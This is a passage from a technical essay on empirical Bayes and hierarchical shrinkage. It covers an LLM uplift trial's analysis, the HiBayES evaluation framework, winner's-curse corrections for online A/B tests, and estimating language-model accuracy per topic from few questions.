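Lᵢ is 1 for the LLM group and 0 for the internet group. αⱼ reflects how easy the task is, βⱼ is the effect of LLM access on that task, and uᵢ is the participant's general skill. The αⱼ share one distribution, the βⱼ another and the uᵢ a third, so an extreme βⱼ based on few successes moves towards the effects on the other tasks. The model includes uᵢ because one person's five results are related. Without it, the model would count a talented participant's successes as independent evidence.

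For a typical new task of this kind, the model estimates that LLM access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling therefore moved the core ratio from below 1 to above it. The raw ratio used only the nine people who finished all three tasks, while the model also used everybody who finished one or two. (The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence, since the two intervals describe different quantities.)

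#### Choosing among four models

The four candidate models differed in whether they included participants' skill and whether they pooled the tasks or estimated each one separately. Hong and colleagues compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates the log probability a model assigns to each outcome when fitted to all the others, then adds up these values. A higher total means better predictions.

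| | Tasks pooled | Tasks separate |
|---|---|---|
| With participants' skill | −309.0 | −310.8 |
| Without it | −362.7 | −364.9 |

Including skill improved the score by about 54, so the data clearly support it. Pooling the tasks improved it by only about 2, while the standard error of each score is around 16. The standard error of the difference would be smaller, because all four models predict the same outcomes, but an improvement of 2 is still weak evidence. The case for pooling therefore rests mostly on the prior judgement that these tasks have something in common. Picking the best of four scores could also introduce a winner's curse, but it probably did little harm here, because the four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates and differed mainly on single tasks.

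#### An interval that includes no effect

The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, the ratio that means no effect, so the trial did not establish either that LLMs helped or that they made no difference. Under the model, the probability of some benefit on a typical task is 85.5%.

The upper end of the interval is more informative. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an increase from 18.8% to 40.4% on the core tasks, a ratio of 2.15. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted an increase from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios lie inside the model's interval for the core tasks, so the trial can't exclude a benefit of the size it was designed to detect. A tenfold benefit is hard to reconcile with the data. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

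These conclusions depend on an analysis the researchers chose after the trial, and on treating five tasks as a sample from a wider population of tasks. The spread of a population is even harder to estimate from five tasks than from eight schools.

The results also come from mid-2025 models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks of the trial. Pooling can't extend the results to 2026 models, because no participant used one.

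### HiBayES: hierarchical models for AI evaluations

Evaluations of the language models themselves can also be small, especially when one attempt at a long task costs hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical framework for such data, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The accompanying software reads the logs of Inspect, the institute's own evaluation tool.

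One of its examples compares two language models on two domains, coding and reasoning, each with two benchmarks. The number of correct answers on a benchmark is binomial, and the logit of the success rate has a nested structure:

benchmark effect ~ Normal(domain effect, τ²_benchmark)

domain effect ~ Normal(language model's effect, τ²_domain)

language model's effect ~ Normal(μ, τ²_model)

Each benchmark estimate shrinks towards its domain, each domain towards the language model's overall level, and each language model towards the common mean. All three spreads have half-normal priors with a scale of 0.1 logits. Statistical models that cross benchmarks with agents need a different layout, which a later section covers.

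In a simpler example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains, because it gives equal weight to each domain instead of each question. Averaging the two domain scores would have much the same effect.

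#### Comparison with ordinary error bars

The usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/m), gives 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, practically the same as the hierarchical model. With more than a thousand questions per domain, the data weight is close to 1, so the model shrinks the estimates little. Luettgau and colleagues observe that ordinary standard errors are narrower than the model's intervals and warn that this can make evaluators overconfident. But their error bars extend one standard error to each side, while a 95% interval extends nearly two.

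Repeated attempts are a better reason to use a model with levels. Luettgau and colleagues also ran several language models ten times on each of 165 agent tasks, and on most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Ten identical results on one task give about as much information about a language model's overall ability as one result. If this happened on every task, an error bar that treated the 1,650 attempts as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A statistical model in which each task has its own success rate avoids this mistake, but so do standard errors clustered by task.

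In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues also use a questionable rule that treats two language models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. An interval from 20 questions can easily contain one from 2,000 simply because it is so much wider. To show equivalence, an evaluator would have to decide in advance which differences are negligible and find that the whole interval for the difference between the models falls within that range.

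#### Very small samples

The framework's largest promised benefit is for groups with fewer than about 20 observations, where the priors on the spreads also have a large effect. Suppose a language model answers 9 of 20 coding questions correctly and 17 of 20 reasoning questions. The raw difference is 40 percentage points, or about 2.5 standard errors on the logit scale. The half-normal prior with scale 0.1 from the Claude example makes large differences between domains very improbable, and a normal approximation suggests that it would shrink the difference to less than 2 points. A prior with scale 1 would leave just under 30 points. The original example had thousands of questions, enough to outweigh the narrow prior, but 40 are too few.

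*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a conference paper that uses the same software, compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. One of these is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related results. As the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps moved only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. This stability is useful, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a narrow prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

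*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a toolkit for small evaluations that uses frequentist methods, including conventional intervals, although it describes Bayesian inference as more principled for small samples and lists a Bayesian version as future work. An evaluator who uses a hierarchical model on a small sample can refit it with a wider prior on the spread. If the estimated difference between domains goes from 2 points to nearly 30, as in the example above, the data are not enough to determine its size.

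## Online experiments: estimating the effects of the changes that were launched

Internet companies try out changes to their products with A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to the current version or the changed one. The difference between the two groups in some metric, such as purchases per user, estimates the effect of the change. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019) reports that thirteen organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Netflix, had together tested more than one hundred thousand treatments. A company typically launches a change if its measured effect passes a threshold, then adds up the measured effects of its launches to show what the testing achieved.

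Unlike in the eight schools example, the company has hundreds of past tests, so it can estimate the spread of the true effects, τ, fairly well. It also keeps every candidate above a threshold instead of only the best one, which leads to a different formula for the bias.

### The bias from passing a threshold

Suppose a signal x is normal around the true effect θ with standard error σ, and the company launches the change if x exceeds c. Measured in standard errors, the noise is z = (x − θ)/σ, and the change passes if z exceeds a = (c − θ)/σ. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution. The average noise in a passing signal is the integral of zφ(z) from a upwards, divided by the chance of passing, 1 − Φ(a). The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral equals φ(a), and therefore

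E[x | x > c] − θ = σ · φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a))

Suppose a change has a true effect of 1 standard error and the threshold is 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance. Then a = 1.96 − 1 = 0.96, φ(a) = 0.252, and the chance of passing is 0.169. The bias is 0.252/0.169, or about 1.5 standard errors, so the reported effect averages about 2.5 standard errors when the change passes.

| True effect, in standard errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
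|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing 1.96 | 2.5% | 17% | 52% | 80% | 98% |
| Average reported effect if it passes | 2.34 | 2.49 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 4.05 |

A useless change that passes looks almost as good as a passing change with a true effect of 1. Among changes that pass, the usual 95% interval contains a true effect of 1 only 85% of the time, and it never contains a true effect of 0, because a change passes only if its interval excludes 0.

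The bias is modest when a test has high power, meaning a high chance of detecting the effect. At 80% power, a common design standard, the overstatement is about 12%. But high power requires very large samples, because most changes have small effects. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) reports eight tests of popular design ideas, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users. The tests had 80% power to detect effects of 0.3% to 2.2% on their chosen metrics, but too little power for revenue per user or the purchase rate. A fresh test would give an unbiased estimate of a launched change's effect, but for the metrics companies care about most, that estimate may be too noisy to help.

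### The total of all launches

Suppose 1,000 tests have true effects that are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation τ equal to the standard error σ. About 83 changes will pass the threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Their reported effects will average 2.6 standard errors and add up to 216, but their true effects will add up to only 108.

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, worked on this problem at Airbnb. As *MUSE* (2025), a paper on tests with several treatments, recounts, they examined how adding up only the significant effects inflates the total and proposed estimators that remove the bias. The reasoning starts from the integral above. A test adds its noise to the total only if it passes, so its expected contribution to the bias is σφ(a), without the division by the chance of passing. The expected bias of the total is therefore

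Σ σᵢ φ((cᵢ − θᵢ)/σᵢ)

The sum runs over all tests, including those that failed, because each had some chance of passing. The true effects θᵢ are unknown, so the method substitutes the signals xᵢ. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, point out that the method corrects the total for a group of launches but doesn't give a corrected estimate for any single launch.

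In the example, the estimated bias averages 121, which lowers the total from 216 to 95, close to the true 108. The correction is slightly too large because the signals are more spread out than the true effects, so more of them lie near the threshold. The error can be larger in other cases. If none of the 1,000 changes had any effect, about 25 would pass by luck and their measured effects would total 58. The estimated bias would average 108, making the corrected total −50 instead of the true 0.

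The alternative is to add up posterior means. With τ = σ the data weight is 0.5, so each launched change's estimated effect is halved and the total averages 108, the correct value. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (Kessler, 2024, Amazon) shows that under a correct normal prior, a 95% interval for this total also has the right coverage. Here that interval is about ±13.

This interval treats the prior as known. If the company estimated τ from the same 1,000 tests, the data weight has a standard error of about 0.02, and an error of that size changes the estimated total by about 5. This error does not average out over many launches, as the noise in single tests does, because the same weight multiplies every signal.

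### Past tests as the prior

To estimate the prior, an analyst collects the signals xᵢ and standard errors σᵢ of past tests on the same metric. Under the normal model, each signal comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ² + σᵢ², and the analyst chooses the μ and τ that make the collected signals most probable. This works even when the tests differ in size.

The archive has to include the failed tests. In the example, the signals for the 83 launched changes have a mean of 2.6 and a variance of only 0.32, because the threshold cut off everything below 1.96. That variance is less than the noise variance of 1, so with only these changes in the archive, the estimate of τ² would be zero and empirical Bayes would assign each of them an effect of 2.6. The total would again be 216, the uncorrected figure.

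Whether past tests resemble the new one is a matter of judgement, and Deng and colleagues mention that experimenters sometimes doubt that they do. A new product may have no past tests at all, while empirical Bayes typically needs 50 to 100. For such cases, they propose a rough method that starts from an expert's guess of the odds that a change has any effect. A test with p-value p can multiply those odds by at most 1/(−e · p · ln p), a known bound. The estimate is the signal multiplied by the resulting probability. With prior odds of 1 to 7, a result at p = 0.05 has at most a 26% probability of being real, and its signal of 1.96 standard errors shrinks to 0.5. At p = 0.001, the maximum probability is 88%, and a signal of 3.3 standard errors shrinks only to 2.9.

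### Robbins's idea and Tweedie's formula

The methods so far assume a shape for the prior, usually normal. In 1956 the statistician Herbert Robbins showed that one can sometimes compute posterior means without choosing any shape, and he gave empirical Bayes its name. His best-known example uses counts. Suppose each customer of a shop complains at a personal rate θ per year, and the number of complaints x follows a Poisson distribution. Multiplying the Poisson probability of x by θ gives (x + 1) times the Poisson probability of x + 1. Averaging over all customers then gives

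E[θ | x] = (x + 1) · m(x + 1)/m(x)

where m(x) is the share of customers with x complaints. If 9,000 customers had no complaints and 800 had one, those with none should average 800/9,000, or about 0.09 complaints, next year. The distribution of θ has dropped out of the calculation.

For normal noise there is a similar result, which Robbins credited to Maurice Tweedie. Let g be the unknown distribution of true effects and m the density of all signals, so that m(x) is the integral of g(θ) times the normal density of x around θ. Differentiating that normal density with respect to x multiplies it by (θ − x)/σ². The derivative of m is therefore m(x) · (E[θ | x] − x)/σ², and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

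E[θ | x] = x + σ² · d/dx log m(x)

Where signals become rarer as x increases, the slope of log m is negative, so the estimate is below x. Slightly smaller true effects are more common there than slightly larger ones, so a signal at x more often comes from a smaller effect with positive noise than from a larger effect with negative noise. With a normal prior centred on zero, the slope is −x/(τ² + σ²), and the formula reduces to wx, where w is the usual data weight.

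Estimating the slope directly from a histogram of past signals is hard for the largest signals, where the slope matters most, because few past tests produced signals that large. The formula also assumes that all tests have the same standard error, and Deng and colleagues note that direct estimation fails when sample sizes vary. An extension called NEST allows for unequal standard errors, but it did poorly in their comparison, partly because about 500 past tests were too few for it.

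### Effects with fat tails

Most product changes have little effect, but a few have large effects. This kind of distribution has fat tails, meaning that large values are much more common than under a normal distribution with the same spread. Deng and colleagues say that in mature products, a metric like revenue may not move at all in 70% to 80% of tests.

As in the baseball example, a prior with heavier tails corrects large signals less. In Tweedie's formula the reason is the slope of log m, which levels off at −√2/τ under a double exponential prior, so the correction never exceeds √2σ²/τ. (Heavy-tailed noise has the opposite effect, since an extreme signal is then more likely to be an extreme error.)

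The table compares posterior means under three priors, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of true effects τ = σ. Under the last prior, 80% of changes have no effect, and the effects of the rest are normally distributed with a variance of 5σ².

| Signal, in standard errors | Normal prior | Double exponential prior | 80% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
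| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The prior with many zeros shrinks a barely significant estimate towards zero much more than the normal prior does, and it shrinks a very large one much less.

Deng and colleagues found this pattern in real tests. They randomly divided the users in each of 1,026 experiments into halves A and B, then selected the 168 experiments with p < 0.1 in half A. Because selection used only half A, the estimates from half B were unbiased. Effects that were small in half A nearly vanished in half B, while large effects mostly held up. The bias was also larger in experiments with fewer than 20 million users.

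### Empirical Bayes and supervised learning at Microsoft

Analysts can also use split experiments to correct estimates by supervised learning, as Coey and Cunningham proposed in 2019. The analyst trains a regression on past experiments to predict the effect estimated in half B from the effect estimated in half A. The noise in half B averages zero and is independent of half A, so the best prediction of the half B estimate is also the expected true effect given the half A estimate. The regression therefore estimates the posterior mean directly, without the analyst having to specify a prior.

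Deng and colleagues compared both approaches on more than 1,000 week-long experiments from one business unit of a large product, each with at least a million users. They used a random half of the experiments for training. In each remaining experiment, they applied each method to half of the users and compared the results with the other half. One metric measured user engagement and the other page-loading time. The results below cover the tests that were significant at the 5% level, 68 for engagement and 75 for loading time. Errors are root-mean-square errors in the paper's units, and coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the outcome.

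| Method | Engagement: error | Coverage | Loading time: error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.38 | 81% | 6.89 | 81% |
| Linear regression | 7.21 | 88% | 7.48 | 83% |
| Regression on posterior means | 5.17 | 91% | 4.34 | 96% |
| Normal prior | 5.47 | 85% | 5.82 | 88% |
| Double exponential prior | 4.97 | 91% | 5.09 | 91% |
| Three-part prior | 3.33 | 94% | 3.93 | 95% |
| Regression that includes the three-part prior | 3.35 | 96% | 4.12 | 96% |

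Linear regression did worse than no correction, partly because a single slope can't fit experiments that differ so much in size. Regression became competitive only when its inputs were posterior means, which already account for sample size.

The best method, which Deng and colleagues named Ghidorah, was a prior with three parts: an effect of exactly zero, a normal distribution for small improvements, and a double exponential for rare breakthroughs. It reduced the error by 48% for engagement and 43% for loading time, compared with 14% and 16% for the normal prior.

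The normal prior did poorly because it relies on a single estimate of τ, which a few large effects had pushed up. As a result, the method hardly shrank anything, although most changes did little. For engagement, the ratio of posterior variance to σ², which under a normal prior equals the data weight, averaged 0.86. Under the three-part prior, the ratio averaged 0.21.

A normal prior can make estimates less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. In a simulation where 90% of the changes had no effect and the rest had fat-tailed effects, its error on significant results was 2.70 after training on 1,000 past tests, compared with 2.40 without correction and 1.52 for the three-part prior. When the simulated effects were normal, the three-part prior was almost as accurate as the normal one, with an error of 0.73 compared with 0.72. The evidence for the three-part prior's advantage on real tests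 comes from only about 70 significant results per metric, all from a single business unit.

### Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage at Meta

Meta's method allows for fat tails in a different way. In the model of Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, each test has its own prior variance:

xᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, σᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ Normal(m₀, λᵢτ²)

λᵢ ~ InverseGamma(r/2, s/2)

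Here xᵢ is the ratio of the average outcome with the change to the average without it. "Hybrid" refers to the combination of a global scale τ, which applies to all tests, and a local factor λᵢ, which applies only to test i. The method estimates m₀, τ, r and s from past tests. Averaging over λᵢ would give the true effects a t distribution, which has fat tails. The method avoids this averaging by fixing λᵢ at its most probable value given the signal. The posterior is then normal, with a data weight of λᵢτ²/(λᵢτ² + σᵢ²), and a company can compute it instantly for thousands of tests.

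A signal far from m₀ makes a large λᵢ more probable, which raises the signal's data weight. With r = s = 4 and τ = σ, for example, the weight is 0.42 for a signal 2 standard errors from m₀, 0.59 at a distance of 4, and 0.89 at a distance of 8. Setting every λᵢ to 1 gives Kessler's normal prior, which Mudd and colleagues call global shrinkage. All three signals would then get a weight of 0.5.

The method doesn't explicitly correct for selection, because posterior means under a correct prior don't need it. Mudd and colleagues describe an exception, in which a team tests the same change to a recommendation system many times and analyses only the tests that passed. Every test measures the same fixed effect, and the discarded tests contained information about it, so the analysis has to model the selection.

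Mudd and colleagues simulated tests that had to pass a 5% significance threshold, with three kinds of wrong assumption. In the first, the analyst assumed a mean effect of zero when the true mean was higher. In the second, the true effects had fat tails but global shrinkage assumed they were normal. In the third, which they call hidden selection, a change had to pass on two correlated metrics but the analysis used only one. They report that hybrid shrinkage beat the uncorrected estimates in every setting and was generally less affected by wrong assumptions than global shrinkage, which was worse than no correction when the tails were very fat. Under hidden selection, however, hybrid shrinkage had less bias than global shrinkage but a larger squared error, and its intervals were wider than necessary. When the assumed prior was right, global shrinkage was best, as theory predicts.

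A check on real data used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, and compared each estimate with the result of the repeat.

| Method | Mean absolute error × 1,000 | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.280 | 92% |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

Hybrid shrinkage reduced the error by 21%. As with the later batting averages, noise in the repeats probably makes this improvement look smaller than it is. The coverage figures are too imprecise to distinguish the methods, since with 167 experiments each has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. They also suggest that selection was mild in this sample, because strong selection would have pushed the coverage of the uncorrected intervals well below 90%, as it did for the significant results at Microsoft.

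### Intervals without a prior

A company without a suitable archive can correct for the selection directly. If only signals above c count, the right comparison for x is a normal distribution cut off at c. For any possible true effect θ, the chance that a passing signal is at least as high as x is

[1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((c − θ)/σ)]

The values of θ for which this chance lies between 2.5% and 97.5% form a conditional 95% interval. The value of θ that makes the chance 50% is a median-unbiased estimate, which is too high as often as it is too low.

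*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops such estimates and intervals for the best-performing of several treatments. If the errors are independent, the runner-up's signal replaces the threshold c, because the winner had to exceed it. The guarantee requires no prior and holds for every set of true effects and for whichever treatment wins.

The cost in width depends on how narrowly the winner passed. For a threshold of 1.96, the formula above gives these results in standard errors:

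| Signal | Median-unbiased estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | −0.5 | −13.2 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 4.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 to 4.3 | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | −0.8 to 4.9 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.7 to 6.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 |

A signal of 4 needs almost no correction, but we learn very little from a signal of 2.2, because even a change with a strongly negative effect would produce a signal just above the 1.96 threshold on the rare occasions when it passed.

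Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid interval, unrelated to Meta's use of the word. Its 95% coverage holds only on average over the treatments that might have won, but it avoids extreme widths. It combines the conditional interval with a projection interval, which is wide enough to cover all the treatments at once and therefore covers the winner. For ten independent treatments, a 95% projection interval extends 2.8 standard errors to each side of the signal. The hybrid interval always stays inside a projection interval with somewhat higher confidence, such as 99.5%, which would limit it to 3.5 standard errors on each side, however close the runner-up came.

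Deng and colleagues used their Microsoft data to test a related method of conditioning, which takes the most probable θ given that the signal passed. For significant results, its intervals were about 2.3 times as wide as the usual ones. They contained the outcome 99% to 100% of the time, so they were wider than a 95% interval needs to be. The method's point estimates had errors of 3.88 for engagement and 5.27 for loading time, both lower than under the normal prior but higher than under the three-part prior.

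For a measured effect of 2.5 standard errors, a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of one standard error (τ = σ) gives an estimate of 1.25 standard errors and an interval from −0.1 to 2.6. This interval is less than a third as wide as the conditional interval. All of the extra precision comes from the prior, which may not apply to a change unlike the company's earlier ones.

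## A language model's accuracy by topic when each topic has few questions

Evaluators often want to know how accurate a language model is on a particular topic, such as a rare disease or the law of one jurisdiction. A benchmark may contain thousands of questions but only ten on that topic, so the highest and lowest topic scores depend heavily on luck. In the online experiments, every estimate was shrunk towards one common value. We usually know something about each topic before seeing its score, so we can use a regression to predict the model's accuracy on that topic and shrink the score towards that prediction instead.

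Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this approach in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They used four small open models of that time, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2b.

### Three estimates of the same accuracy

The topic average x_g is the share of topic g's n_g questions that the language model answers correctly. Its noise variance σ_g² is about x_g(1 − x_g)/n_g.

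The regression prediction r_g comes from a statistical model fitted to scores on other topics. Fogliato and colleagues used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Its inputs were a numerical representation of the topic's text, the language model's average confidence in its answers, and which language model and task were involved. These predictions are less noisy than topic averages, but they don't capture what is peculiar to a topic.

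The empirical Bayes estimate blends the two:

θ̂_g = r_g + w_g(x_g − r_g), with w_g = A/(A + σ_g²)

This is the posterior mean from the earlier cases, with r_g in place of the common mean. A is the variance of the true accuracies around the regression's predictions, so √A is the spread the regression leaves unexplained. When the regression predicts better, A is smaller and the posterior mean stays closer to the prediction.

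The estimate of A comes from subtracting the noise variance, as for τ² in the earlier cases, and it is valid only if the noise in x_g did not influence r_g:

A = max(0, average of [(x_g − r_g)² − σ_g²])

Separate targets also ease the choice of comparison set, because topics that differ in known ways no longer have to share one mean.

The idea comes from official statistics. In 1979 Fay and Herriot wanted to estimate income per head in US places with fewer than 1,000 people, where the 1970 census provided only noisy sample estimates. They fitted a linear regression and shrank each place's estimate towards its prediction, allowing for differences in noise between places. The resulting estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample estimates or county averages, and the Census Bureau used them in a federal revenue-sharing programme. Statisticians call this field small-area estimation.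 Fogliato and colleagues' version can use any predictive model instead of linear regression.

### A small topic and a large one

Suppose the regression predicts 60% accuracy for each of two topics and the unexplained spread is 8 percentage points, so A = 0.08² = 0.0064. A language model scores 80% on both topics, but one has 10 questions and the other has 200.

For the small topic, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2/10 = 0.016. The data weight is 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.016), or 0.29, and the estimate is 60 + 0.29 × 20, or about 66%. For the large topic, σ² is 0.0008, the data weight is 0.89, and the estimate is about 78%.

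The formula for the noise variance causes trouble at the extremes. If the language model answers all 10 questions correctly, x(1 − x)/n is zero, which gives the topic average a weight of 1 and leaves the score at 100%. This will happen about 11% of the time for a topic with a true accuracy of 80%. An evaluator can avoid the problem by calculating the noise from the predicted accuracy, as 0.6 × 0.4/10:

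| Correct answers out of 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, noise from the topic's own score | 66% | 72% | 100% |
| Estimate, noise from the predicted accuracy | 64% | 66% | 68% |

Fogliato and colleagues give the formula based on the topic's own score. When a topic has very few questions, this formula corrects the best-looking scores least, although those scores most need correcting.

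### Cross-fitting

A flexible regression can fit noise. If its training data include a topic's own score, the prediction for that topic moves towards the score, the distance between the two shrinks, and the estimate of A comes out too low. In the extreme case, the regression reproduces every topic's raw score exactly. The estimate of A is then zero, and the blend puts all its weight on predictions that are identical to the raw scores.

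Cross-fitting prevents this. Fogliato and colleagues split the data into two halves, fitted the regression on the first, and used it to predict the scores in the second. They estimated A from those predictions and computed the blended estimates for the second half. Then they swapped the halves and repeated the steps.

### What the 2024 experiment found

The main experiment used 12 multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, HellaSwag and part of BIG-bench. Eight were already divided into topics or tasks, and an algorithm grouped questions with similar text in the other four. Fogliato and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each dataset, roughly in proportion to topic size, and treated a language model's accuracy on the full dataset as its true accuracy.

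On average, the blend's mean squared error was 30% lower than the topic averages' and 20% lower than the regression's. Because a topic average's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of questions, adding about 43% more questions per topic would also reduce it by 30%. The full dataset includes the sampled questions, and this overlap probably favoured the topic averages a little.

In a separate experiment, every topic had the same number of questions. The table gives the median ratio of mean squared errors across datasets. A ratio below 1 means an improvement on the topic averages.

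| Questions per topic | Regression | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression alone becomes a poor choice as the number of questions per topic grows, because its bias remains while the noise in the topic averages falls. The blend keeps some advantage even at 50 questions per topic.

Topic content contributed little to these gains. When Fogliato and colleagues removed one group of inputs at a time, the error rose most without the indicators for the language model and without its confidence scores, and changed little without the text representations. The predictions varied between language models but hardly at all between topics for the same model, so the method mostly shrank each topic's estimate towards that model's overall accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues expect the James–Stein estimator to perform similarly in such cases. The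 experiment is good evidence for shrinkage, but weaker evidence that a regression on topic descriptions improves on a plain mean.

The blend did worse than the topic averages on BIG-bench tasks that require generated text. Its mean squared error was 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for the topic averages and 0.0195 for the regression, which correspond to typical errors of about 4, 3 and 14 percentage points. With A near 0.0195 and noise of 0.001, the data weight would be 0.95, and the blend should have done slightly better than the topic averages. Some assumption must have failed, and a likely one is that A is the same for every topic. If the regression is especially bad for some small topics, a common A pulls their estimates too far toward it. This matters because niche topics, the main reason for using the method, tend to have few questions and may also be the hardest to predict from the rest.

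The blend's squared error was 55% lower than that of the topic averages on SQuAD2.0 and 21% lower on TriviaQA, two other text-generation datasets. In additional tests on tables of data about people, the regression alone beat the blend on two datasets with fewer than ten groups. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that these datasets had too few groups to estimate A well, the same difficulty as with the eight schools.

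### Intervals that are right on average

The blend's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time on most datasets, and were about 20% narrower than the intervals for the topic averages. This coverage is an average over topics, which is a weaker property than the usual coverage for each topic separately.

An ordinary 95% interval contains a topic's true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples, whichever topic it is. Intervals with 95% average coverage only need to reach that rate on average across topics. If 90 topics have 97% coverage and 10 have 77%, the average is 95%, but the interval for each of those 10 topics misses the true accuracy 23% of the time.

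The method comes from Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*. For a topic with a fixed true accuracy θ, the blend has a standard deviation of wσ and is biased towards the prediction r. The size of this bias, measured in those standard deviations, is

b = (1 − w)(θ − r)/(wσ)

An interval that extends χ standard deviations to each side of the estimate then misses θ with probability Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b). We don't know b for any single topic, but if all topics have the same noise, b² averages σ²/A over them. Armstrong and colleagues choose χ so that the average chance of a miss is at most 5% for every distribution of b with that average b². Their recommended version also uses an estimate of how heavy the distribution's tails are, which makes the interval shorter.

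The more common interval, θ̂ ± 1.96σ√w, assumes that the true values are normally distributed around the predictions. If they are not, its coverage can fall to 74%. For a topic with almost no data, the estimate is nearly r and the interval extends about 1.96√A to each side. By Chebyshev's inequality, up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of the true values can lie at least that far from their predictions. The loss of coverage shrinks with more data. As a rule of thumb, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it stays below 5 percentage points if the data weight is at least 0.3. The topic with 10 questions above has a weight of 0.29, just under this threshold.

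When the true values are normally distributed, the robust interval is at most 11.4% longer than the interval that assumes they are, provided the data weight is at least 0.1. In simulations with 100 to 500 groups and normal noise, the robust interval's average coverage was never more than 3.2 percentage points below 95%, while the other interval's fell as low as 79%.

Coverage is lowest for topics that the regression predicts badly, and shrinkage also makes the estimates worse for roughly the same topics. Nobody can identify these topics reliably from the scores, since a surprising score may be noise. Some loss of coverage is unavoidable if the intervals are much shorter than the ordinary ones. Armstrong and colleagues cite a result that intervals with 95% coverage for every parameter can be at most 15% shorter on average.

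An evaluator who cares about a known group of topics, such as medicine, can add an indicator for that group to the regression. Coverage then holds on average within the group, as long as the unexplained spread is similar inside and outside it. But the indicator doesn't ensure coverage when the evaluator looks at all the scores and then quotes the interval for the highest one. Armstrong and colleagues derive a separate version of their intervals for estimates selected by size.

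### A few human labels and many automatic ones

Sometimes an evaluator needs an interval that holds for each task separately. Prediction-powered inference can provide one when cheap automatic scores are available for every item and human labels for only a few. In its basic form, the estimate for a task is

average automatic score on all N items + average of (human label − automatic score) on the n labelled items

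If automatic scores average 0.80 over all items, but human labels average 0.08 lower than the automatic scores on the labelled items, the estimate is 0.72. Because people label a random sample, subtracting this difference corrects the bias of the automatic scores even when they are bad, though bad scores make the interval wider.

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, extend the method to many related tasks. To estimate the result for one task, they use the labels from all the other tasks to learn how automatic scores correspond to human ones. For example, an automatic 0.9 might usually correspond to a human 0.7. They fit this relationship as a curve that never decreases, use it to adjust the target task's automatic scores, and then correct the result with that task's own labels.

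With this method, the other tasks influence only the automatic scores, whereas shrinkage changes the final estimate directly. If the tasks are unlike each other, the translation is poor and the interval is wide, but the estimate stays unbiased. For such cases, Emmenegger and colleagues offer a variant that also learns from the target task's labels and gives them more influence when the shared translation fits badly.

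Their case study examined whether language models answer election questions differently after a user mentions a race or a party. Each of 72 tasks compared two versions of the prompt on one language model, using 186 questions. People rated how similar the two answers were in meaning for 40 questions per task, with five ratings for most pairs of answers, while GPT-5 mini scored all 186. The variance of the estimate for one task is

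(1/n)(1 − n/N)S²

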